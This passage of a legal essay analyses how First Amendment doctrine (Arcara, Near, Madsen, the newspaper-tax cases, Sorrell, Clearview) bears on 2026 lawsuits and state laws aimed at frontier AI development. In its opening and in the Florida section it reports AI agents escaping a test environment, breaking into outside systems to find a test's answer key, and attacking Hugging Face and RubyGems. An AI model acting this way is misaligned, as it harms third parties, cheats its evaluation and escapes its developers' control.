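An AI agent is a system that can act on its own, for instance by running commands on a computer. Tone describes an incident in which an OpenAI model, during a hacking test, escaped its test environment, reached the internet and broke into other organizations' systems to look for the test's answer key. He thinks the First Amendment may matter less in such cases because the legal claim concerns what an AI system does rather than what it tells people.

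An agent typically works by writing commands that other software executes, so the model still produced text. But under *Corley*, the DVD case, instructions to a computer are not protected speech merely because they consist of words and symbols. If an agent deletes a hospital's records, the loss does not depend on anyone reading the command. A negligence suit over the failure to secure the test environment would fit *Arcara* very well, because neither the damage nor the missing precaution has anything to do with expression.

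The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids anyone from accessing computers without authorization, is another general law that could apply to the same break-in. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) compares rogue agents to the self-replicating program in *United States v. Morris* (1991), which damaged university, government and military computers without further direction from its creator. The Second Circuit upheld the creator's conviction. Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm, notes that no court has yet applied the act's criminal provisions to autonomous hacking by an AI agent, and that the act requires knowledge or, in some circumstances, intent. A careless developer might therefore escape prosecution but still lose a negligence suit.

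Carelessness could be hard to prove if nobody can explain why a model misbehaved. Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes letting a jury hear a case without further evidence of carelessness if the model's behavior closely resembles an intentional tort or a crime. Applying that rule to a break-in would raise no speech issue, but if the model had written something defamatory, the usual constitutional limits on libel suits would still apply.

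The remedy could still affect speech. If the hospital wins damages, the company has less money to spend on its chatbot, but *Arcara* plainly permits that effect. A judge might instead order the company to take the whole model offline, which would also cut off people who had used it only to ask questions. *Arcara* gives that order some support, since the store's law-abiding customers also stood to lose their bookstore because of what other people did there. But the bookseller could reopen at another address, while the company could not offer the same model elsewhere if the order covered every use of it.

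The 2026 lawsuits that ask courts to halt model development seek even broader orders under general law. In the hospital's case, a judge could bar the company from letting the model run commands on outside computers while leaving the chatbot available. A New York court following the *Arcara* remand would probably expect the state to try that narrower order first.

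## The 2026 lawsuits asking courts to halt model development

In 2026, Florida and a group of four nonprofits filed separate suits asking courts to stop companies from developing more capable AI models. The plaintiffs invoke consumer protection, negligence, unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to businesses generally rather than to AI specifically. Under *Arcara*, a state can enforce general laws like these against non-expressive conduct without First Amendment review. But besides payment for past harm, these plaintiffs want orders that would prevent future models from being developed, and courts might treat such orders as prior restraints.

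### Florida v. OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a Highlands County court on June 1, 2026. Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it was neither, and that it collected personal data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts, including claims under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and claims for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance.

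Two of the counts resemble the duties in frontier AI bills. Florida alleges in the negligence count that OpenAI did not adequately test ChatGPT's safety, and in the gross negligence count that Altman released the ChatGPT-4o model without enough safety review. If Florida won on these counts, OpenAI would face something like a testing duty and a care duty, although no legislature had passed either.

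Most of the injuries Florida describes, though, happened because somebody read ChatGPT's answers. The state alleges that the chatbot helped mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, and its nuisance claim refers to ChatGPT "encouraging self-harm, violence, eating disorders." OpenAI could argue that *Arcara* does not cover these claims, because they depend on what ChatGPT told people.

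In June, Florida asked for damages, civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and orders against misleading marketing and the collection of children's data. It did not specifically ask the court to halt development.

The two sides first fought over which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court because the complaint cites a federal children's privacy law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida replied that it was using the federal law only to show that OpenAI had broken a state one. The federal court sent the case back because it had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims of that kind, as Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported on September 10. A First Amendment defense would not have changed the result, since a defendant generally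 cannot move a case to federal court just by raising a federal defense. If OpenAI raises one, Florida's state courts will rule on it first.

On September 28, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without "third-party approved safety guardrails" while the case continues (motion quoted in Slashdot, *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development*, 2026). The motion relies heavily on what OpenAI's agents did outside any conversation. They had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, attacked the coding service RubyGems and tried to hack US government websites. Florida also quoted people at OpenAI who had called for outside limits on AI development. The state's lawyers wrote, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast" (quoted in Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026).

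Stan reports that Florida's motion also asks the court to keep minors off ChatGPT, to limit the chatbot's human-like manner, including its use of first-person language, and to stop it from prolonging conversations. These requests would be harder to defend than the one about guardrails. An order that keeps a chatbot from writing "I" controls the wording of its answers, unlike an order to isolate a model from the internet during training.

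OpenAI did not publicly accept the invitation. A spokesperson said the company wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). OpenAI had already announced that it was pausing training on its most capable models until it had additional safeguards, so the disagreement is partly about who decides when the safeguards are good enough. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

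### The nonprofits' suit

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two SpaceX AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

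- recursive self-improvement of AI systems;
- developing artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across the board) or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

Hacking and escaping are actions, and a company could improve a model recursively without anyone outside the company reading its output. "Catastrophic risks" is a broader category. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) accuses the companies of building systems that "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks." If a system spreads weapons by explaining how to make them, the companies can argue that this part of the case is about speech.

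The nonprofits sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, whose ban on unlawful business practices lets plaintiffs enforce other laws. They argue that the companies have created a public nuisance by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computers. Private plaintiffs cannot win damages under the statute, but they can seek an injunction if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

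According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the groups want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems. This would amount to a cap on capability, which is broader than Florida's proposal because a company could not avoid it by adding safeguards.

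Much of the complaint consists of the companies' own warnings. For example, the plaintiffs quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. The First Amendment generally allows plaintiffs to use a person's statements as evidence, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993). But a prediction about the whole technology is weak proof that a particular company's next model will cause a disaster. Using executives' warnings against their companies may also lead them to issue fewer warnings.

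### No known First Amendment defense so far

No First Amendment defense was publicly known in either case by early December 2026. In California, a defendant normally has 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint, so the companies there may not have had to answer yet. Bot Mutiny found no response from any of them as of November 13. In Florida, OpenAI's known arguments were about which court should hear the case.

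OpenAI may well raise a First Amendment defense later. In a separate suit, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University. She has told a federal court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Her claim depends on what ChatGPT told the gunman, so a free speech defense fits her case more naturally than it fits a dispute over hacking.

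An injunction in the California case would be government action even though private nonprofits brought the suit, because the Supreme Court in *Cohen* treated a state court's enforcement of a private promise as government action.

### Near v. Minnesota: a nuisance law against a newspaper

In 1925 Minnesota passed a law that let judges shut down any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. Two years later, Jay Near and a partner began publishing the *Saturday Press*, an antisemitic weekly that accused Minneapolis officials of tolerating gangsters. After nine issues the county attorney sued, and a judge permanently barred the publishers from putting out a newspaper of that kind.

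The Supreme Court reversed 5–4 in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes focused on how the law worked rather than its "nuisance" label. Officials could take a publisher to court over what he had printed, and the judge could silence him unless he proved that it was true and published with good motives. To publish again, he had to satisfy the court that the new paper would be acceptable. Hughes called this "the essence of censorship." Under the ruling, officials could still sue for libel but could not block future issues.

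The *Saturday Press* was declared a nuisance because of its articles. In *Arcara*, the nuisance was illegal sexual activity by customers at a bookstore. Florida makes both kinds of claim against OpenAI. If the court halts development because OpenAI's agents break into computers, the order resembles the bookstore's closure, which the Supreme Court allowed. If the court does so because ChatGPT encourages violence, OpenAI can compare itself to Near, the newspaper's publisher. Florida's lawyers would do better to base the request for guardrails only on the break-ins.

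Hughes allowed exceptions, such as stopping someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, though the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. The nonprofits might cite these examples to justify stopping a model that could explain how to make a biological weapon. But that judge could read the article before deciding, while a judge who halts training cannot know what the finished model would have written or whether its developer could have removed the dangerous parts.

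### The Madsen standard

Some injunctions restrict speech for reasons unrelated to its message. In *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), protesters kept obstructing access to an abortion clinic in Melbourne, Florida, after a judge ordered them not to. The judge then issued a broader order that set a 36-foot buffer zone, limited noise, and created much larger zones where protesters could not approach patients or picket outside the homes of clinic staff.

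The Supreme Court held that such an order must "burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest." This is stricter than the test in *Ward*, which prohibits a law from burdening *substantially* more speech than necessary. Chief Justice William Rehnquist explained that an injunction, unlike a law that applies to everyone, binds particular people and carries a greater risk of censorship and selective treatment. Justice Antonin Scalia wanted strict scrutiny instead.

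The Court upheld the buffer around the clinic's entrances and driveway because narrower measures had failed. It also upheld the noise limits. But it rejected a ban on signs that patients could see from inside, since the clinic could close its curtains, and it rejected the two 300-foot zones as too broad.

Rehnquist also denied that the order was a prior restraint. The protesters could still express their views outside the buffer, and the judge had restricted them because of their past unlawful conduct, not their opinions.

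OpenAI's complaint about rules for "just one company" fits Rehnquist's reasoning well. Florida could answer that its request targets OpenAI because of what OpenAI's agents did. The nonprofits sued five of the largest developers, which reduces the worry about selective treatment, but the order they seek would not bind other developers.

The *Madsen* test is required only if an order burdens speech. If training a model is not expression, and nobody else has a right to the finished model, a court could follow *Arcara* and skip the test. A cautious judge might apply it anyway, much as the justices applied intermediate scrutiny in *TikTok*.

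### Three possible orders

An order to stop all training is neutral in that it restricts computation regardless of what the model might later say, and it would leave today's chatbots available. But if the First Amendment applies, this order is the hardest to justify under *Madsen*, because it would stop models that could never hack anything along with those that could, and developers could not avoid it by taking precautions. The plaintiffs' best answer is that models can be dangerous while companies are still testing them, so a ban on deployment alone would come too late. That is a good reason to regulate training, but it does not show that every kind of training is too dangerous to allow. Courts also usually want proof that a threatened harm is likely before they prohibit an activity altogether, and past break-ins do not establish that every future model will cause a catastrophe.

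Florida's request to allow training only with outside safeguards would burden less speech, because OpenAI could continue once it had them in place. But if an outsider must give approval and may refuse for any reason, or never answer, OpenAI would be in much the same position as Daniel Bernstein waiting for an export license. A judge might also think of Near having to prove that his next newspaper would be acceptable. The court could avoid most of this by writing the requirements itself. It could require OpenAI to keep the model off the open internet during training, log the model's actions, and let an independent engineer confirm that staff can shut it down. None of these requirements depends on what the model says, whereas a requirement that the outsider approve its answers about suicide or politics would.

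A judge could instead stop one dangerous deployment, for instance by forbidding OpenAI to run a particular agent on outside computers until it fixed the fault that led to a break-in. The model would remain available for conversation. This order is the easiest to defend as a rule of conduct because it would respond to unlawful access that had already happened, the harm would not depend on anyone reading the agent's output, and the company could restore the service by fixing the fault. Even if a court applied *Madsen*, the order would burden little speech.

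A narrow order loses this advantage if the judge objects to the model's advice. Minnesota lost its case even though it had shut down only one newspaper. A narrow order also does little for the nonprofits, because a judge who waits for a particular agent to do damage cannot prevent the first disaster. An order requiring specific safeguards during training would do more to prevent it and would still be fairly easy to defend, provided the safeguards limit what the model can do and not what it can say.

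## Minneapolis Star and Arkansas Writers' Project: duties that fall on a few companies

OpenAI objected that Florida's proposed order would bind "just one company." The main duties in the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI statutes fall only on large frontier developers, perhaps half a dozen firms. A law that covers so few firms can raise a First Amendment problem even if the activity it regulates isn't expressive, because *Arcara* made an exception for laws that single out people engaged in expression. That exception comes from cases about taxes on newspapers and magazines.

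### Grosjean: a tax on thirteen newspapers

In 1934 Louisiana imposed a 2 percent tax on the advertising revenue of publications with a circulation above 20,000 copies a week. Thirteen newspapers had to pay it, while four competing dailies just under the threshold and the state's 120 weeklies did not. Nearly all the taxed papers opposed Senator Huey Long, who dominated Louisiana politics. Long and the governor sent state legislators a circular that accused "lying newspapers" of a vicious campaign and called the measure a tax on lying.

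In *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the tax. Justice George Sutherland compared it to the newspaper duties that Parliament first imposed in 1712, which critics called "taxes on knowledge" because they kept cheap papers from ordinary readers. Newspapers must pay ordinary taxes, he wrote, but Louisiana had designed this one to limit the circulation of information. He did not mention the feud, and he left it unclear whether the tax failed because of the legislature's motive or because of the way it singled out certain papers. The difference matters to AI developers because they will seldom find evidence of motive as damning as Long's circular.

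### Minneapolis Star: a tax on paper and ink

Minnesota exempted newspapers and magazines from its general sales tax. In 1971 it began taxing publishers 4 percent of the cost of their paper and ink, although no other business paid such a tax on the materials in goods it made for sale. In 1974 the state exempted the first $100,000 of paper and ink that a publication used each year.

Because of that exemption, only 11 publishers owed any tax in 1974, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). They put out 14 of Minnesota's 388 paid-circulation newspapers. Three of the 11 owed less than $1,000. The Star Tribune company paid $608,634 of the $893,355 the state collected, or about 68 percent. The next year 13 publishers paid, and the company again paid about two-thirds of the total.

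Eight justices voted to strike down the tax, though nothing apart from its structure suggested the legislature wanted to punish anyone. Justice O'Connor's majority opinion gave two reasons. The first was that Minnesota had singled out the press. If a legislature sets a general tax too high, it angers everyone who pays. A tax on the press alone lacks that political check, so officials can threaten to raise it to discourage criticism. Unless "some special characteristic of the press" justifies the different treatment, a court will suspect that the state is targeting expression. The state must then show a compelling interest that it cannot achieve without treating the press differently. Minnesota wanted revenue, which it could have raised by taxing businesses generally.

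O'Connor's second reason was that the exemption left a few large papers to pay almost all of the tax. Minnesota replied that large publications impose more social costs and can better afford it. O'Connor doubted this because the state gave no comparable break to small businesses outside the press. She thought the tax had begun to look like "a penalty for a few of the largest newspapers." Justice White joined only this part of the opinion and thought it was enough to decide the case.

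Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, calculated that the general sales tax would have cost the Star Tribune about $3.7 million over two years, while the paper and ink tax cost it about $1.2 million. He argued that a state does not abridge the freedom of the press by saving a newspaper money. O'Connor answered that a state with the power to treat the press separately could later treat it worse, and that judges are not good at comparing the burdens of different taxes.

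Her answer would help a developer challenging SB 53, because the developer would not have to prove that the present duties are expensive. It could argue that a state with special rules for a few AI companies can tighten those rules whenever officials dislike the output of the companies' models.

### Arkansas Writers' Project: exemptions by subject

Arkansas taxed sales of goods at 4 percent but exempted newspapers and "religious, professional, trade and sports journals." The *Arkansas Times*, a monthly magazine with a circulation of about 28,000, had to pay because it covered a variety of subjects. Its publisher believed no other Arkansas magazine paid the tax, though the state thought two others did.

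In *Arkansas Writers' Project, Inc. v. Ragland* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for a magazine that challenged Arkansas's tax. Justice Thurgood Marshall considered the tax worse than Minnesota's because officials had to examine a magazine's content to decide whether to tax it. The exemption poorly served the state's stated aim of helping "fledgling" publishers with small audiences, because it covered even the richest sports magazine but not a struggling magazine on a subject such as gardening.

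Arkansas had also argued that the magazine had nothing to gain from the suit, since a court could cure the inequality by making the other magazines pay. The justices rejected this because it would have shielded every such law from challenge. A frontier developer could therefore sue over its special treatment even if the state might respond by extending the duty to smaller companies.

Justice Scalia, dissenting, viewed the exemption as a subsidy. A legislature may subsidize some speech without subsidizing all of it, and he found it implausible that a 4 percent tax had inhibited the magazine. He worried that the majority's reasoning would also threaten cheap postal rates for certain nonprofits and federal money for the Kennedy Center. His argument offers less support to a state defending an AI safety law, because a developer outside an exemption must run tests or follow a protocol and can be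 fined if it doesn't, which is more coercive than missing a subsidy.

### Leathers and Turner: when a special burden is allowed

In 1987 Arkansas extended its sales tax to cable television while newspapers and magazine subscriptions remained exempt. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the tax by seven votes to two in *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991). O'Connor wrote that a tax on speakers is suspect if it singles out the press, targets a small group or depends on content. A burden on a small group can distort public debate much as a content-based law does, because its members may represent only a limited range of views. Arkansas taxed about 100 cable systems with varied programs under a law that also covered electricity, hotel rooms and repairs.

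In dissent, Marshall inferred from the majority opinion that three speakers were too few and 100 were enough, but he asked what would happen if a state had 50 cable companies, or 25. He also pointed out that most communities had only one cable operator, so the tax might disadvantage a single speaker in any given town.

| Case | Who bore the burden | Who escaped it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Grosjean* (1936) | 13 newspapers | 4 other dailies and 120 weeklies | Struck down |
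| *Minneapolis Star* (1983) | 14 newspapers in 1974 | The other 374 paid-circulation newspapers | Struck down |
| *Arkansas Writers' Project* (1987) | One to three magazines | Newspapers, and magazines on the listed subjects | Struck down |
| *Leathers* (1991) | About 100 cable systems | Newspapers, magazine subscriptions and, until 1989, satellite television | Upheld |

Half a dozen AI developers would be close to the top of this table. But the number of companies does not decide the question, because a state can still rely on the "special characteristic" that O'Connor mentioned in *Minneapolis Star*.

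The U.S. Supreme Court accepted such a justification in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), which concerned a federal law that made cable operators carry local broadcast stations. The operators argued that Congress had singled them out. According to the official summary of the decision, reproduced in the University of Oregon's *J385* course materials, the special treatment was justified because cable operators had a "bottleneck monopoly" that threatened the survival of broadcast television. The majority also noted that the rules bound every operator with at least 300 subscribers and that an operator could not reduce its obligations by changing its programs.

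In *Turner*, the Court applied intermediate rather than strict scrutiny, but it still required evidence from the government. It sent the case back for more proof that broadcasters were in danger and upheld the rules only in 1997, by five votes to four. In *TikTok*, the Court applied the same "special characteristic" reasoning to a law that named a single app, relying on the app's size, its data and its exposure to Chinese control.

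### The challenge to a frontier AI law

A developer would first point to the number of companies covered. If a state's main duties bind six firms, they bind fewer speakers than Minnesota's tax did, and the state can draw little support from *Leathers*.

The developer would add that these firms' best-known products are made of text. *Minneapolis Star* helps it most here, because the Court reviewed a tax on ink on the ground that the buyers were publishers, even though buying ink expresses nothing. On the same reasoning, the developer would have to show that the law singles out speakers, but not that running a safety test is expressive. A court that accepts Salib's view that a model's output is nobody's speech would probably reject this argument, while one that accepts Barthold's comparison with newspaper editors would go on to ask why the state treats these companies differently.

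Finally, officials can easily threaten a small group of companies. A governor angry about how chatbots describe an election could propose heavier penalties for frontier developers without alarming car makers, hospitals or most software companies. This risk matters even though AI companies are rich and have plenty of lobbyists, because the Court was concerned with what the structure of the tax would allow officials to do. It did not ask how much influence the Star Tribune had in the Minnesota legislature.

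### The state's defense

A state has at least three answers, and the tax cases do not treat them equally well.

**The law selects companies by a physical measure of risk.** Its computation threshold does not depend on the content of a model's output. This clearly distinguishes the law from the Arkansas magazine tax, but not from Minnesota's tax. The Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's tax even though it applied to paper and ink, which are also physical, and its $100,000 exemption did not depend on what a newspaper printed.

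The better distinction is that Minnesota taxed paper and ink to raise money, whereas a state uses computation to identify models that may have dangerous capabilities. Under intermediate scrutiny, computation does not have to be a perfect measure of danger, but it should bear some relation to it. Minnesota's tax matched the size of the papers only loosely. The Minnesota Supreme Court noted in *Minneapolis Star, Etc. v. Com'r of Revenue* that larger papers did not always pay more. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with much less computation, a fixed threshold will have a similar defect. Yearly resets like those in SB 1047 would reduce this problem.

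**A safety duty is not a tax on output.** Minnesota lost partly because it could have raised the same revenue from businesses in general. A state has no such alternative when it wants to find out whether an AI model helps people make weapons. It has to impose the duty on the companies that have the models, just as Congress had to impose the duty to carry broadcasters on companies that owned cable systems.

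The duty is still subject to review despite that answer, because O'Connor wrote about regulation as well as taxes, and *Turner* concerned regulation alone. A testing duty also costs money, so a legislature could punish a disfavored developer as effectively as with a tax by requiring hundreds of expensive tests with no clear connection to catastrophic harm.

The state can argue that a computation threshold exempts small firms because they pose less danger, but that argument is much harder to make for the $500 million revenue threshold. A company with $100 million in revenue might train a model as capable as Google's and still escape most of SB 53. If the state says that large companies can better afford the work, it repeats an argument that failed in *Minneapolis Star*.

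The state does have two precedents in its favor, both from 1946, in which the Supreme Court let Congress exempt certain small newspapers from the federal wage law while enforcing it against larger ones. O'Connor distinguished one of those cases in 1983 because its exemption treated small papers like other small-town businesses. A state that regularly spares small firms from expensive rules could argue that it is treating small AI companies the same way. It could also drop the revenue threshold and rely on computation alone. That might bind a few more companies, but the state could then justify the remaining exemption on grounds of danger.

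The strength of the special-characteristic defense also depends on the duty. The defense fits a shutdown duty well because frontier models, unlike newspapers, can run as agents that do damage faster than people can respond. A care duty is harder to justify this way because negligence law already binds these companies along with everyone else, so the state would need to show why catastrophic AI risks require more. A release condition needs the most evidence of the five duties because the few companies it binds could lose the right to offer a model at all.

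### Worked example: three versions of a testing duty

Suppose a state requires companies to test, before releasing a product, whether it would substantially help someone make a biological weapon. The list of companies covered changes, but the test and the penalty for skipping it stay the same.

In the first version, the duty applies to everyone who sells technology with both peaceful and dangerous uses in biology, including companies that make DNA to order, manufacturers of laboratory equipment and developers of AI models. The duty resembles the wage and antitrust laws that newspapers must obey. An AI company would have trouble arguing that the state had singled out speakers, and under *Arcara* a court would probably apply only rational-basis review.

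The legislature could undermine this version by adding exemptions. Arkansas also began with a general tax, but its exemptions for other publications left at most three magazines paying it. In *Minneapolis Star*, O'Connor accepted the federal wage law's exemptions for seamen and farmworkers because they were isolated. If lobbyists for the DNA and equipment companies won exemptions until only AI developers remained, the law would no longer be general in practice.

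In the second version, the duty applies to all large AI developers, whether their models write essays, design proteins or control laboratory robots. There are few such companies, and most of them may make chatbots. But the state can explain the duty by their products' shared ability to do or guide skilled biological work. If a court regards the developers as speakers, *Turner* suggests intermediate scrutiny. The state would then struggle to defend the duty if tests on existing models showed that only much larger or more specialized systems were dangerous.

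In the third version, the duty applies only to companies that make chatbots. A developer of a protein-design system would be exempt even if its system were more useful to a weapons maker. Arkansas's tax had a similar gap, since a rich sports magazine qualified for an exemption supposedly meant to help weaker publications. A judge would want to know why the legislature had regulated only products used for conversation.

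The state might answer that a protein-design system is useful mainly to experts, while a chatbot can guide an amateur through every step. That may well be true, but the difference lies in what people learn from reading the chatbot's answers. The state would therefore be defending its choice of companies based on the communicative impact of their products, and a court could reasonably apply strict scrutiny.

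It would almost certainly do so if the legislature then exempted chatbots devoted to religion or sports. *City of Austin* allows officials to read a message to apply a neutral rule, but this exemption, like Arkansas's, would depend on the message's subject.

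## Sorrell v. IMS Health: whether building a model is speech

The press tax cases help an AI developer only if a court regards the developer as a speaker. A developer can argue that it is one without showing who wrote the model's answers. The Supreme Court has said that creating information is speech, and training a model creates information. But the Court said this while striking down a drug marketing law, whose purpose was very different from a frontier AI law's.

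### Vermont's limit on prescription records

Drug companies send sales representatives called detailers to doctors' offices to promote brand-name drugs. A detailer can sell more if she knows what a doctor prescribes. Pharmacies record this information when they fill prescriptions, and many sell it to data-mining firms, which turn it into reports and lease them to drug companies.

In 2007 Vermont restricted this trade. Without a doctor's consent, pharmacies could not sell records identifying that doctor or allow anyone to use them for marketing, and drug companies could not use them for marketing. Others could still use the records for purposes such as health care research. The act also funded a program to teach doctors about cost-effective prescribing, including the use of drugs whose patents had expired.

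In *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc.* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the restrictions by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the law "burdens disfavored speech by disfavored speakers." It apparently let a university use the records to argue for generic drugs but barred a detailer from using them to argue for a brand-name drug. The legislature had also stated its purpose openly, finding that the goals of drug marketing were often "in conflict with the goals of the state" and that doctors were hearing mostly one side.

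Vermont said it was protecting doctors' privacy, but the records remained available to almost everyone except marketers. The state also wanted to lower costs and improve public health. Kennedy replied that the law could do so only by making detailers less convincing, and that "fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it." The law failed both strict scrutiny and the more lenient test for commercial speech, so he did not choose between them.

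The state also argued that selling data is conduct, not speech. A federal appeals court had accepted this argument about a similar law, comparing prescription data to beef jerky. Kennedy answered that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech," a line that AI developers can now quote. But he did not need that line to decide the case. He found a "strong argument" that the records were speech, then ruled that the law would fail even if they were a mere commodity, just as a state may not stop trade magazines from buying ink.

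Kennedy also confirmed that laws aimed at commerce or conduct may burden speech incidentally. For example, a ban on race-based hiring may require an employer to take down a sign that reads "White Applicants Only." Vermont could not rely on this rule because its law depended on who was speaking and what they wanted to say.

Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the law was ordinary business regulation. It did not forbid anyone to say anything, he argued, and the records existed only because the government required pharmacies to keep them. He noted that regulators constantly treat companies differently according to the subject being regulated. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the labels of drugs but not of furniture, and drug companies must test their products before selling them. He feared that if every such rule that affected a company's message had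 to pass heightened review, judges would return to the era of *Lochner v. New York* (1905), when the Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. Kennedy replied that the Constitution does not enact an economic theory but "does enact the First Amendment."

Breyer's worry matters for AI because a pre-release testing duty looks a lot like the drug-testing rules he described. Kennedy did not suggest that those rules were in danger. He objected to a law that let a company sell its drug but made it harder for the company to recommend it.

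### The case for training as speech

A developer could use *Sorrell* to argue that training a model creates information. The resulting weights record, for example, that "dog" is more closely related to "puppy" than to "cat." This is information about language and, indirectly, about the world, and nobody had it in that form before. It wouldn't have to contain an opinion to count as speech, because *Sorrell* relied on earlier cases that had treated a credit report and the alcohol content on a beer label as speech.

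If training creates information, then releasing a model disseminates it. On this view, a condition on releasing a model restricts speech directly, and a testing duty at least delays it. The comparison with ink would extend the argument to a law that limited computing power or training data, since a developer needs both to make a model.

The argument is also far too broad. A car company creates information when it crashes a prototype into a wall, and so does a chemist who mixes an explosive to test its power. A state may regulate both experiments without meeting a First Amendment test, because it is regulating the crash and the explosion rather than the information they produce. Kennedy was discussing people who already had information and wanted to pass it on. His reasoning therefore supports a right to publish a finished model more strongly than it supports a right to train one free of safety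 rules.

A testing duty also has the opposite effect from Vermont's law, which kept information from people who wanted it. The duty makes a developer find out something it may not know. The developer can still object to the cost, the delay and the records it has to write, but it would have trouble claiming that the state is keeping information from anyone. A shutdown duty is even less like the law in *Sorrell*, since requiring a company to be able to turn off its own computers doesn't reduce what anyone can learn.

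Release conditions are the duties most vulnerable to the argument. Kennedy was particularly hostile to laws that protect people by denying them truthful information, and a state does something similar when it blocks a model's release because its answers are too useful. The state can reply that Vermont feared doctors would be persuaded to make poor choices, whereas a person who asks for help with a nerve agent has already decided what to do. *Sorrell* did not involve information that helps someone commit a crime, so it does not settle whether that difference is enough to justify a release condition. *Holder* is more relevant to that question.

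*Sorrell* also affects how a legislature should write exceptions. Vermont's exception for research helped show that the state was targeting marketers. A state that lets qualified researchers obtain a model's weights should therefore base the exception on something related to the danger, such as a laboratory's security. If the state admitted universities but excluded companies that campaign against AI regulation, the exception would help show that it was targeting those companies.

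### Clearview AI: turning public photographs into data

Courts have already considered a case about a company that collected public material from the internet and computed numbers from it. Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from websites and turned the faces into "faceprints," sets of measurements that let customers identify a stranger from a new picture. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get people's consent before collecting such data. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview for violating the act, and Clearview argued that the First Amendment protected its work.

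An Illinois state court refused to dismiss the case against Clearview on August 27, 2021, according to the ACLU's *Illinois Court Rejects Clearview's Attempt to Halt Lawsuit Against Privacy-Destroying Surveillance* (2021). EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief opposing Clearview, reports that the judge found that faceprinting "involves expression and its predicates" and deserves some First Amendment protection. But she applied intermediate scrutiny and held that the consent rule passed.

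Clearview's case differed from Vermont's mainly in the law's exemptions. The Illinois act also exempted certain organizations, but according to Law Street Media, the judge found that the exemptions did not appear to favor any viewpoint, so she treated the act as content-neutral.

A federal judge handling separate suits against Clearview reached the same result in February 2022 under the *O'Brien* test. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Valentine's Day Order Gives No Love to Clearview AI's First Amendment Arguments* (2022) reports that the act satisfied each contested part of the test.

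Training a language model is similar enough to faceprinting that a court could use this approach. It would accept that computing weights from public text is partly expressive, and then apply intermediate scrutiny. The burden on a developer would often be lighter than Clearview's, because a developer can run a safety test without anyone else's cooperation, while Clearview could hardly have asked everyone in its photographs for consent.

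The developer would answer that its product has more to do with public debate than faceprints do, because people ask chatbots about elections, medicine and religion. EFF supported intermediate scrutiny partly because faceprints do not address matters of public concern and Clearview's purposes were solely commercial. Both Clearview decisions also came from trial courts at an early stage, so other judges need not follow them. The Federalist Society's *ACLU v. Clearview AI* describes the Illinois ruling as in tension with *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020). In *Barr*, the Supreme Court found a ban on robocalls content-based because it exempted calls collecting government-backed debts.

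### Whose speech is it?

Clearview's software does little but measure faces, while a chatbot can write about almost anything. Peter Salib thinks this versatility is why a chatbot's output is nobody's protected speech. Companies design these systems to produce countless ideas that no one at the company has thought of or agrees with. He compares the developer to a parent, who is not expressing their own views when their child speaks. The user isn't the author either, because asking another person a question doesn't make someone the author of the answer. If Salib is right, *Sorrell* does little to help developers, because no one with First Amendment rights is communicating the information.

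Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson reach the opposite conclusion in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They agree that AI programs have no rights of their own, and they think the companies' rights may protect some output. But they rely more on users' rights to read what they like and to use AI to create their own speech. Salib's comparison works well for someone who asks a chatbot when a war began, but less well for someone who has it draft a letter to a senator, corrects the draft and sends it under her own name.

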